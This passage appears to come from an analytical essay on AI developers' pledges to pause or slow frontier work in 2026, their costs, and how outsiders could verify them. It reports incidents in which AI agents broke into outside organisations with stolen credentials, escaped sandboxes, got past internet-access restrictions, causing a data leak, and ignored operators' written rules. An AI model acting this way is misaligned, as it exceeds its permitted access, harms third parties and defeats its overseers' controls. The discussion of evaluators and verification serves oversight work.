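| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic's working test for "highly capable" is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

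The table omits the situation people fear most, a close race against one careless rival. Anthropic would have no duty to delay in that race, because it would not be clearly ahead and its competitors would not all be safe. The first commitment also ends when Anthropic loses its lead, so a rival could release Anthropic from it by catching up.

In principle, Anthropic's commitment fits well with OpenAI's charter. If Anthropic came close to AGI first and OpenAI judged it careful enough, OpenAI would stop competing, and Anthropic's longer lead might then oblige it to slow down. But Google would still be competing, and each company would decide for itself whether its condition had been met.

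Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered all such commitments by AI companies worthless. He asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. The company can answer that it changed the policy openly, and that a promise it could not keep would have protected nobody. But competitors reading its next pledge will remember that it kept this one while compliance was manageable and replaced it before reaching the levels where it expected compliance to become very hard.

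Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026, and it still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

### Withholding Mythos

According to the dates Amodei gives, Anthropic already had Claude Mythos in the month it dropped the pause commitment. It withheld the model from the public until June, a decision that did not depend on what any rival did. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Mythos found more than ten thousand serious software flaws in the first weeks of the programme for selected organisations, so many that the difficulty became repairing them fast enough.

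An unauthorised group gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model on the day it was announced in April, according to Tech Trenches. Anthropic had given its first partners access weeks earlier, and the post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company's new policy required it to publish a risk assessment at that point.

OpenAI did not hold back in the same way. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports that sceptics argued in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had performed about as well as the early version of Mythos on a range of cybersecurity tests, and that its launch had caused no catastrophe. This could mean either that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger or that the repairs made in the intervening weeks had helped. In the second case, the delay did some good even though a rival ended it.

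Amodei thought the delay harmed Anthropic far more than the sceptics thought it helped. Tech Trenches quotes an October post in which he said that withholding Mythos from February to June had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is his own estimate, made months after the delay. A company that can't sell its best model certainly loses revenue and publicity while its rivals catch up.

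But Anthropic could still use Mythos for its own research. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export* cites informal estimates by employees that the model made their work about four times as fast, and a much lower outside estimate of 1.55 times. If all research went 1.55 times as fast, four months would produce what would otherwise have taken 6.2 months. The real gain was probably smaller, since older models also help with research and faster work by individuals doesn't speed up everything else. Still, Anthropic gave up part of its market lead while keeping private use of a model that could put it further ahead in research, which would only partly reassure a rival worried about recursive self-improvement.

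### A pause if the others pause

On 4 June Anthropic published its most explicit conditional pledge. The company wrote that if systems existed for developers around the world to check one another, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that others at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. This wording is weaker than "we will". *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) describes the company as urging an industry-wide pause, but Anthropic endorsed having the option of one.

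Under the proposal's strict conditions, several well-funded laboratories in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to be able to confirm that the others had stopped. Fudan University's centre for AI governance, in Shanghai, takes this to mean that both the United States and China would have to participate. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* calls the proposal an extremely complex form of arms control and adds that time is short, since Anthropic admits that earlier verification systems took decades to build.

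Anthropic also explained why it would not pause alone. It said a pause by one laboratory could begin immediately but "accomplishes much less", because it would change who was ahead without starting the wider discussion the world needs. OpenAI's closest equivalent was a passage in Altman's April principles, where he expected periods when the company would have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". He did not say what would trigger such a period or promise to stop.

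### The case for slowing alone

Amodei thinks a company can change an industry by "showing by example that responsible practices are possible". The evidence supports this for safeguards and staged releases. OpenAI completed its nine-month staged release of GPT-2, and Anthropic put its third safety level into effect and stayed in business. But by June 2026 no company was known to have carried out a long halt in training under any of these pledges, so other companies could not judge from these examples whether they would survive one.

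Amodei's "Race to the Top" also relies on responsible practices to attract staff and customers. He says they drew many of Anthropic's thousands of recruits, but nobody outside the company has counted how many, and he claims a similar effect on customers only "sometimes". Anthropic was worth almost $1 trillion by June 2026, according to Nolan, so its earlier caution had not ruined the company. But it was also selling some of the best models, which would attract staff and customers anyway.

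The argument about norms has the best evidence. Other groups imitated OpenAI in 2019, and companies wrote safety frameworks after 2023. The first mover's example seems to have made a difference, although some companies might have written frameworks anyway as governments grew more interested in AI. Most of what others copied required little sacrifice. A university gives up almost nothing by releasing a model incrementally, and a framework commits a company to very little until its models become dangerous.

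Restraint could also make a company's political advice easier to believe. Anthropic had hoped to adopt safeguards itself at each important threshold, then use what it learned to persuade governments and other companies to do the same. By 2026 it conceded that the thresholds were too ambiguous for this and that discussions about safety had made little progress in the federal government. Its June statement had a related problem, because the company was calling for an option to pause while preparing to sell shares to the public, and it was giving nothing up at the time. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* describes the warning as politically fraught. Amodei's delay of November 2026 at least required him to give something up to support his advice.

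### The case against

Anthropic made the opposing argument in version 3.0 of its own policy. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Society faces the total risk from all developers, so a company that made only its own models safer might leave everyone in more danger.

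Whether slowing alone reduces the overall risk of catastrophe depends partly on how much safer it makes the company and how much it lowers the company's chance of winning. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful company and a careless one are equally likely to build a dangerously powerful AI first. The risk of catastrophe is 5% if the careful company wins and 15% if the careless one does, so the overall risk is 10%. If the careful company slows down, its own risk falls to 3%, but its chance of winning falls from 50% to 30%. The overall risk then rises to 11.4%, the kind of increase Anthropic fears.

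That assumes the first mover's restraint has no influence on the rival. If it persuades the rival to take enough care to bring its own risk below 13%, the overall risk falls after all. So slowing down could be justified even if it changes the rival's behaviour only a little.

The argument also depends on the company that slows down being the more careful one. If both companies started at 5%, one slowing down would reduce the overall risk to 4.4% even if the other changed nothing. Most companies think of themselves as the careful one. OpenAI said in its 2018 charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective, and Anthropic warned in 2023 that too much caution would leave safety researchers studying models far behind the frontier. Both may have been sincere, but at most one can be the safer company, and the argument gives both a reason to keep going.

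Despite the prediction about lost influence, short delays in releasing a model look survivable. Rivals did move ahead when Anthropic held Claude back in 2022, and NDTV summarises Amodei's account as saying that the company lost its market lead because of the decision. But less than four years later Anthropic was in front again, with enough influence for its essays to make international news. Keeping Mythos from the public for four months did not push it out of the frontier group either.

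These cases are much weaker evidence about a pause in training. During each one, the company gave up sales but could keep developing and learning from its models. A year without training new models would be far riskier, particularly if rivals were using AI to speed up their own work. The critics of slowing alone may well be right about that risk, but there is no test of it in the record up to June 2026.

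### Conditional pledges as a middle way

A conditional pledge is meant to avoid this danger. In 2025 hunger strikers protesting against the AI race demanded that company heads publicly make one. Hassabis and Amodei came close to doing so in January 2026, when both spoke in favour of a pause if every competitor joined. Semafor reported the following month that both men had suggested no company could slow down alone without regulation. Anthropic put a version of the pledge in writing in its June statement.

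Tech Trenches called Anthropic's pledge "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will." Marcus thought Anthropic would never pause alone, or while China remained a competitor. They are probably right if the pledge requires everyone to pause, since a single refusal would release all the others. Anthropic's condition is somewhat narrower because it covers only developers at or near the frontier, but it also requires a way to verify the pause, which nobody has built.

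Amodei has since made the June pledge harder to believe. In November he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. He prefers slowing down to stopping, and the pledge covers slowing down too. But rivals now know that he doesn't expect or want anyone to take up the company's offer to pause.

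Defenders of conditional pledges reply that a company can show it is willing to pause at little risk to itself. A company that believes its rivals would never stop has no reason to prepare for a joint pause. If each rival says publicly that it would join one, the company can raise its estimate of the chance that they would stop, perhaps enough to pass the trust threshold. Governments would also learn that the companies might accept a common rule, and a company that refused to join after the others had met its terms would have to explain why.

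A conditional pledge carries little risk for the company making it, so one such pledge should change a rival's mind only slightly. A company that intended to keep racing could safely make the same promise if it expected someone else to refuse. In Lindskold and Finch's experiment, players cooperated more after an unconditional promise than after a conditional one. If every company promises to stop once it has seen the others stop, they can all keep their promises without any of them slowing down.

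A common starting date would help with this last difficulty, as would an independent body to decide whether each company had met the terms. Anthropic wrote in June that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who adjudicates, but its own pledge specified none of these. Anthropic could decide on its own which rivals must take part, what evidence it would accept and how long the pause would last, and publish those terms. Outsiders could then tell whether the pledge required the company to pause.

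## What AI companies did alone from July to December 2026, and who followed

By the end of August 2026, accidents had led both OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some of their training. Neither waited for the joint, verified pause that Anthropic had described in June.

### Pauses after accidents

On 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face with stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 18 August Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. An unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

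Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Pretraining researchers worked on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs.

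These pauses are weak evidence of good intentions, because a careless company may also stop after an accident if customers and regulators are watching. Suppose that 95% of careful companies and 85% of careless ones would pause after a serious accident. A rival that was 30% confident that a company was careful should be only 32% confident after seeing it pause. If nothing had gone wrong, perhaps 40% of careful companies and 10% of careless ones would pause, so seeing a pause should raise the same rival's confidence from 30% to 63%.

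A forced pause can also end once the company has fixed the fault. Anthropic's reaction was a little more informative than a forced pause alone, because a company that only wanted to repair its testing could have kept working on new features.

Meta and Google had similar accidents. When Meta's Muse model broke into another company, Meta blamed a misconfigured test. Google disclosed on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but only after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal, KTVU reports. Rivals can probably learn more from four months of silence than from a prompt pause, because a careful company has less reason to keep quiet.

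Some of the pressure to slow down came from inside the companies. In July, employees of frontier developers published an open letter on pacing, which Amodei linked to in his September essay. Axios reported that by the start of September the companies had adopted "pacing" as a mild term for what they were doing and had "joined forces" to sign a *Pacing the Frontier* letter, but that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" and said he expected AI companies to slow down voluntarily (Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026)).

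### A promise and a match

In his first essay on pacing, published on 12 September, Amodei presented OpenAI's accident as a reason for everyone to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He therefore asked every frontier company to act as if the accident had happened to it. A company that did so would accept the drawbacks of a pause voluntarily, so its rivals could learn more from its pause than from a forced one.

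He did not ask anyone to stop training, and his only unconditional promise was to admit embedded evaluators. Researchers from METR, the nonprofit he named as an example of an evaluator, had already been working inside Anthropic since 12 August, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). This is the clearest case among company pledges since 2018 of one frontier developer promising to copy another's step.

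But Altman may not have needed much persuading. The day before the essay appeared, Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that he had told employees OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading companies. Amodei's essay probably explains why Altman chose evaluators, since his reported remarks to staff were more general. In Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), Altman concedes that shifting focus to safety will have drawbacks, but thinks they are worth accepting to maintain confidence in American AI companies. Some of the drawbacks may have appeared quickly, because the pledges worried some start-ups that buy AI from the two companies (Hornstein, in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*).

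OpenAI has said little about evaluators since then. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with them. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement on the same day, but it doesn't mention evaluators, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI has kept its promise.

Companies will find it harder to match each other on speed than on inspection, because matching on speed may require permission. Amodei wants an American antitrust waiver so that companies can coordinate, and Constantin points out that Europe has no authority they could ask for one.

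### OpenAI's second pause and the White House accord

Later in September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. An agent in a training task had found a gap in the restrictions on its internet access and reached a public chatbot service, which led to a leak of users' images. Agents had also gained unauthorised access to government websites. Webtekno's Turkish news report *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* describes these incidents and says it was unclear in late November whether the pause had ended.

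On 28 September OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. This was closer to a free choice, since the public did not yet have the model. Still, after a summer of break-ins, OpenAI would have faced severe criticism if it had overruled its researchers and something had gone wrong.

The next day, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (also called SpaceXAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Amodei says the accord recommends that the whole industry take steps similar to embedded evaluators. If so, Anthropic's rivals moved some way towards its September commitment within 17 days. But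 the White House brought the companies together, and a company takes much less risk by signing alongside its main competitors than by going first. The accord also leaves companies free to develop AI as fast as they like.

### What Anthropic announced on 30 November

Amodei's second essay described three new limits on Anthropic's own work.

**A delay in pretraining.** Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January because it had decided to require better alignment and security for them than it had at the time, according to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).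 Unlike the June pledge, the delay does not depend on what rivals do. But Anthropic has not published a standard for ending it, and outsiders cannot easily confirm the dates.

Anthropic also reassigned staff and tightened security at the same time. Dozens of technical staff had already moved indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were leaving the teams that build the company's models. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers and says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) also reports that Amodei conceded in his notes that smaller-scale research has continued and will make up for part of the delay.

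**A 14-day wait.** After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait two weeks before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety work is exempt. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compares such a wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from speeding out of control. The wait also gives people time to study a model before it helps build the next one.

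The more a new model helps researchers, the more a wait slows them down. Suppose a new model lets researchers work 20% faster than its predecessor. If they use the old model for 14 more days, they lose a little over two days' work. If the new model doubles their speed, they lose seven days. The rule therefore slows a company most when its models contribute most to building their successors, which is when recursive self-improvement is most dangerous.

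**A hold on general release.** Anthropic will not release new frontier models to the public until the company is better at detecting misuse. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as saying that setbacks in launching models, internally and commercially, had led to "costly delays". The hold limits sales rather than research, so after the 14 days an unreleased model may still help Anthropic's researchers build its successor.

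Anthropic had told investors about the pretraining delay five weeks before the essay. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares, it wrote that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month", as Tech Trenches discovered. Rivals could have read this too, but the company had listed the delay among the risks to its business and had not invited anyone to respond. The restraint became an initiative by Osgood's rules only on 30 November, when Amodei announced it as a deliberate policy and asked others to slow down too.

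### OpenAI's answer

A few hours later, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposes "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and requiring companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they develop AI beyond successive thresholds. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier company should be willing to commit to this.

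Altman and Brockman announced no new restraint by OpenAI in the statement. They didn't delay a model, adopt a waiting period or name a threshold at which they would stop. The only restraint they mentioned was the September pause, which they said had come "at a real competitive cost". They left out the incidents that led to it. Lotz (2026) recalls in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI acted after an internal model got round its security.

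They did publish a record they regard as commercially sensitive, showing how OpenAI's models have improved in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A score of ten means that the model's uncertainty about the next word or piece of a word is, on average, equal to that of a choice among ten equally likely options, so a lower score is better. OpenAI hopes companies could use the measure to set shared thresholds. According to Webtekno, Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture the gains from reasoning step by step before answering. The data also come from OpenAI's own code, so outsiders cannot check them. Still, OpenAI gave up a little secrecy, a small step of a different kind from Anthropic's.

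The statement is most useful as evidence of motive. Altman and Brockman complained of making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". A company in a stag hunt would say this, since its rivals' standards would matter much less to it if it meant to race whatever they did. A company that wanted to keep going and blame the others would also say it. The statement appeared within hours of Anthropic's announcement, so it was probably at least partly ready beforehand, and the announcement may have affected its timing more than its content.

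### Google and the others

Google's head of AI, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that "being at the frontier is priority zero and Google is executing". Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, relayed the interview on 30 November, apparently before Amodei's essay appeared and so not in reply to it. Kavukcuoglu attributed the recent leap in Google's models to AI's help in building better AI, the process Amodei wants to slow down. He said that people at Google would continue to oversee it.

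Two days later a Google DeepMind employee posted a list of the company's releases over the previous few weeks. It included the Gemini 4 models, a model for making decisions, a service for building agents and a generator of virtual worlds, according to the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技's *从研究实验室到AI产品工厂，DeepMind正在改变谷歌* (2026). Google must have planned these products long before the essay, so they show only that it had not slowed down in the autumn, even though Google DeepMind had endorsed the idea of pacing in September.

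A change of leadership has also weakened one of the conditional offers. In January, Hassabis said he would support a pause if every competitor joined. On 5 August he handed the daily running of Google DeepMind to Kavukcuoglu, who is not known to have repeated the offer.

The head of xAI had also endorsed the September essay within two days. Meta's had not, though Meta signed the accord. Neither company, nor any Chinese developer, is known to have responded to Anthropic's delay with one of its own by early December. Chinese companies have a further reason to doubt Anthropic, because it supports keeping advanced chips from them while calling for a slowdown. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) had already pointed out that the June proposal came days after Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares.

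A few days is too short to judge anyone's response to the November delay. Rivals would need to reconsider training plans they made months earlier, and they might wait to see whether Anthropic starts in January.

### Was it about the shares?

The Executive Brief quotes Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, as calling the June proposal "cost-free" rhetoric and "perfectly timed for the IPO". Tech Trenches makes the same charge about the autumn. Amodei called for pacing on 12 September, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later. It released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The second essay came eleven days after trading began. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, although index funds also had to buy them at the close.

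The blog concedes that it cannot prove anyone planned this, and the dates are weaker evidence than they look. Between the two essays, Anthropic had two product launches, a prospectus and a stock market listing. Of the 80 days from 12 September to 30 November, 69 fall within eleven days of one of these four events, so an essay Amodei published on most of those days would have seemed deliberately timed.

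The prospectus also counts in Anthropic's favour. A company that makes false statements to investors risks legal trouble, so Anthropic probably did delay something, and it decided to do so before the listing. If it had wanted to use the delay to attract investors, it could have emphasised it more in October. But the prospectus doesn't rule out that the delay was convenient. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and was about to spend its time and computing power on the later stages anyway.

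Amodei answers in general terms that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its lead for its mission. Moving more than 100 people off the teams that build models is probably better evidence than his essay, because a company that only wanted good publicity could have announced the delay and kept those people building models.

### Would the rules protect the leaders?

Amodei wants Congress to require outside testing, embedded evaluators and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model can help build the next one. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objects that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and shut others out. According to Freedom Bunker, a partisan site, he also complains that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Tech Trenches argues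 that a company trying to reach the frontier would face the same compliance costs as Anthropic with a fraction of the money to pay them.

The rules would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt, but a challenger would be covered as soon as it began to threaten the leaders. The waiting period, however, might well favour challengers. If it applied only to models that advanced the frontier, as Anthropic's own 14-day rule does, a company still catching up would not have to wait.

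Anthropic's lobbying gives the critics stronger evidence. In October, a draft bill it had been promoting in Congress became public. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and it would have to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Two days after the first press report, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would change the part about state laws.

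In the November essay Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly set minimum standards and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also opposed weakening companies' liability for the harm they cause. Mowshowitz, who is otherwise a critic, strongly agrees on both points. A company that wanted regulation mainly for protection would have little reason to accept 50 sets of stricter state rules. The public position is therefore more reassuring than the draft, but Anthropic adopted it after people had objected to the draft.

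### Are the steps too small?

Critics concerned with safety make nearly the opposite complaint. Days before Anthropic's listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Nolan reports that Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, spoke to them.

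An estimate by METR supports them to some extent. It found that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, as the Associated Press reports in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If a single delay wiped out six full weeks of progress in a year and the company worked at this doubled pace for the other 46, it would still make as much progress as in 92 weeks at the old pace. Development over that year would be about 1.8 times as fast as before.

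Amodei is willing to wait 14 days without his rivals, but he wants the law to make them all wait two or three months, about four to six times as long. He calls the 14-day wait an experiment and the six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Both descriptions are fair, and they show how far he thinks a company can go alone.

Another reader of StanislavKrym's post defended this with Anthropic's argument against slowing alone, supposing that development has about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic leads and 60% if someone else does. The reader also noted that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn. Anthropic may therefore have given up less by holding back in November than it would have in June, which makes the delay easier to accept but a slightly weaker signal.

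### Why Amodei wants a law

Amodei agrees with his critics that voluntary steps are not enough. In the November essay he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and that only a law could secure widespread compliance. His proposed law would let the government block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety.

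This fits awkwardly with his "Race to the Top", in which a good example and market pressure lead other companies to follow. The two ideas are compatible if the example is partly meant for legislators. A company that has delayed a model and stayed in business can tell Congress that a speed limit is practical, and Congress can then impose one on companies that would never have delayed a model voluntarily. The United States halted nuclear testing in 1992 through a similar process, after the Soviet example had prompted a bill. Anthropic's delay is due to end in January, around the time a new Congress is seated.

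### Acts, words and neither

OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators is the only direct match for a step by Anthropic, and OpenAI has not yet shown that it has kept it. The September endorsements and the joint statement by Altman and Brockman offered nothing concrete except the perplexity data. OpenAI's pauses were real restraint by its own account, but it was responding to its own accidents and researchers rather than to Anthropic. Google had planned its releases before there was any step to respond to, so they were neither a match nor a refusal. By early December, no rival was known to have postponed a training run because Anthropic had.

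| Move | Stated reason | Condition | Cost to the company | Rivals' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses frontier training (reported 18 August) | A model escaped its sandbox | None involving rivals | Training time; resources moved to safety | No match known; Anthropic's pause followed its own accidents |
| Anthropic pauses some training for several weeks (disclosed around 1 September) | Unauthorised actions by its models | Reassigned teams had to meet security criteria | Training time; about 150 engineers moved; new features halted | No match known |
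| Anthropic commits to embedded evaluators (12 September) | To let outsiders verify safety commitments | None | Secrecy | OpenAI promises the same day to match; similar steps in the White House accord |
| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models (September) | Safety and security work, after several incidents | None involving rivals | "Real competitive cost", by its own account | No match known |
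| OpenAI halts the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra (28 September) | Its researchers' safety concerns | None involving rivals | A major launch | No match known |
| Anthropic delays pretraining by at least six weeks (announced 30 November) | Better security and alignment | Ends when Anthropic is satisfied | Six weeks or more, partly offset by smaller research | Supportive words from OpenAI; no delay by a rival known |
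| Anthropic waits 14 days before new frontier models help to build successors (30 November) | To keep people in control of self-improvement | None; safety work exempt | Slower research for two weeks per model | No match known |
| Anthropic holds back general release of new frontier models (30 November) | Detection of misuse is not good enough | Ends when detection improves | Sales | No match known |
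| OpenAI publishes its perplexity data (30 November) | To help create a shared measure of progress | None | Some secrecy | None known by early December |

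## What outsiders can check

A rival learns almost nothing from an announcement of restraint that a company not holding back could also have made, but inspection can make the claim more informative. Suppose a rival starts out 30% confident that a company is honest, honest companies always pass inspection, cheats always claim to be holding back too, and inspectors catch a proportion *d* of the cheats. The likelihood ratio for a claim that survives inspection is 1 ÷ (1 − *d*). Without inspection the ratio is 1, and the rival stays at 30%. After a passed inspection, its confidence rises to 46% if inspectors catch half the cheats and to 68% if they catch 80%. Inspectors have to catch more than 57% to raise it above 50%, the threshold for matching in the stag hunt.

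So inspectors can miss quite a lot and still be useful. But several of the moves described so far give outsiders hardly anything to inspect. From the most visible to the least, they are:

1. **A withheld product.** Anyone can check whether a model is on sale, but not whether its developer is using it privately. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. The public learned the dates because METR published them in November.
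2. **A published policy.** Readers can compare versions, as they did when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Whether the company obeys the policy is much harder to see.
3. **A delayed training run.** The only outward sign may be a model that comes out late, and models come out late for many reasons.
4. **A limit on internal use.** A company can break such a limit without any customer or competitor noticing.
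5. **A rule inside nuclear command software.** A government cannot show this code to an adversary without helping it plan an attack, and it could change the code the day after the visit. All the promises of human control over nuclear launches have this problem.

### Did Anthropic really delay?

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see when it starts.

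The October prospectus is still the best public evidence for the delay, because misleading investors carries legal risk. In it, Anthropic said it wanted to protect its weights and intellectual property from theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). The same legal risk seems to have made Anthropic more forthcoming in general. In the filing, it described four models getting out of their test environments, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours that Anthropic had not disclosed before, according to Hindustan Times.

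In October the stated reason for delay was theft, while in November Amodei also cited alignment. Tech Trenches infers that both accounts describe the same delay, and the timing makes this likely. The legal risk comes mainly from what Anthropic said it had already decided by October, and it doesn't oblige the company to wait until January. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as committing Anthropic to embedded evaluators but not to pacing on its own.

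METR's dates are relevant to the suspicion that the delay was convenient. Anthropic finished the last of the three unreleased models in September or October, so it may have had plenty of other work for its researchers and chips in November. That doesn't show that it would have waited anyway.

Someone with access can also establish when a training run took place. METR's review ended on 29 October, before the postponed run was due to start, but METR has staff embedded at Anthropic. They could compare the schedule from before the decision to postpone with what happened afterwards, and check that nobody had started the same work under another name. METR is not known to have published such a check by early December. Anthropic has not published a standard for resuming, so METR could not confirm that Anthropic had met it.

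Anthropic could fix much of this with little effort. It could give evaluators its training schedule in advance, so they have a record of the original date, and write down the conditions that must be met before the run begins. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions to slow down. The law that Amodei proposes would also help. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it would require companies to assess the risks before training a new frontier model. An official would then have a reason to know when training started.

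### Did it wait 14 days?

Anthropic's 14-day rule is harder to check than the delay because it depends on three of the company's own judgements: whether a model advances the frontier, when its training ended, and whether research counts as safety work, which is exempt. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it a better research assistant, so the company could in good faith classify much of its research as either exempt or not.

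Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge where the line falls. The blog Tech Trenches objects that Amodei doesn't say whether anyone checks the 14 days, records which jobs used the new model or publishes the record. The blogger gives his coding agents a file of written rules, and one agent twice ignored a rule he had put in capitals. He now trusts only restrictions that software enforces. Anthropic could use software to restrict access to a new model, log every exception and let METR read the log.

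A complete 14-day ban on using the model would be much easier to verify, since any use would be a breach. But it would stop people from studying the model during that time.

### Who the embedded evaluators are

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

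Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can dispute them publicly without revealing the redacted material. Agreeing on these terms was not easy. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic plans two lower levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, works on these terms and is reviewing what Anthropic wrote about chemical and biological weapons in its August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level will see more and won't need permission to publish.

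The evaluators' funding matters as well. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies, though they give it free access to models. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay directly for the work of Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

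OpenAI took a step towards its own promise on 16 November, when it signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes their terms:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
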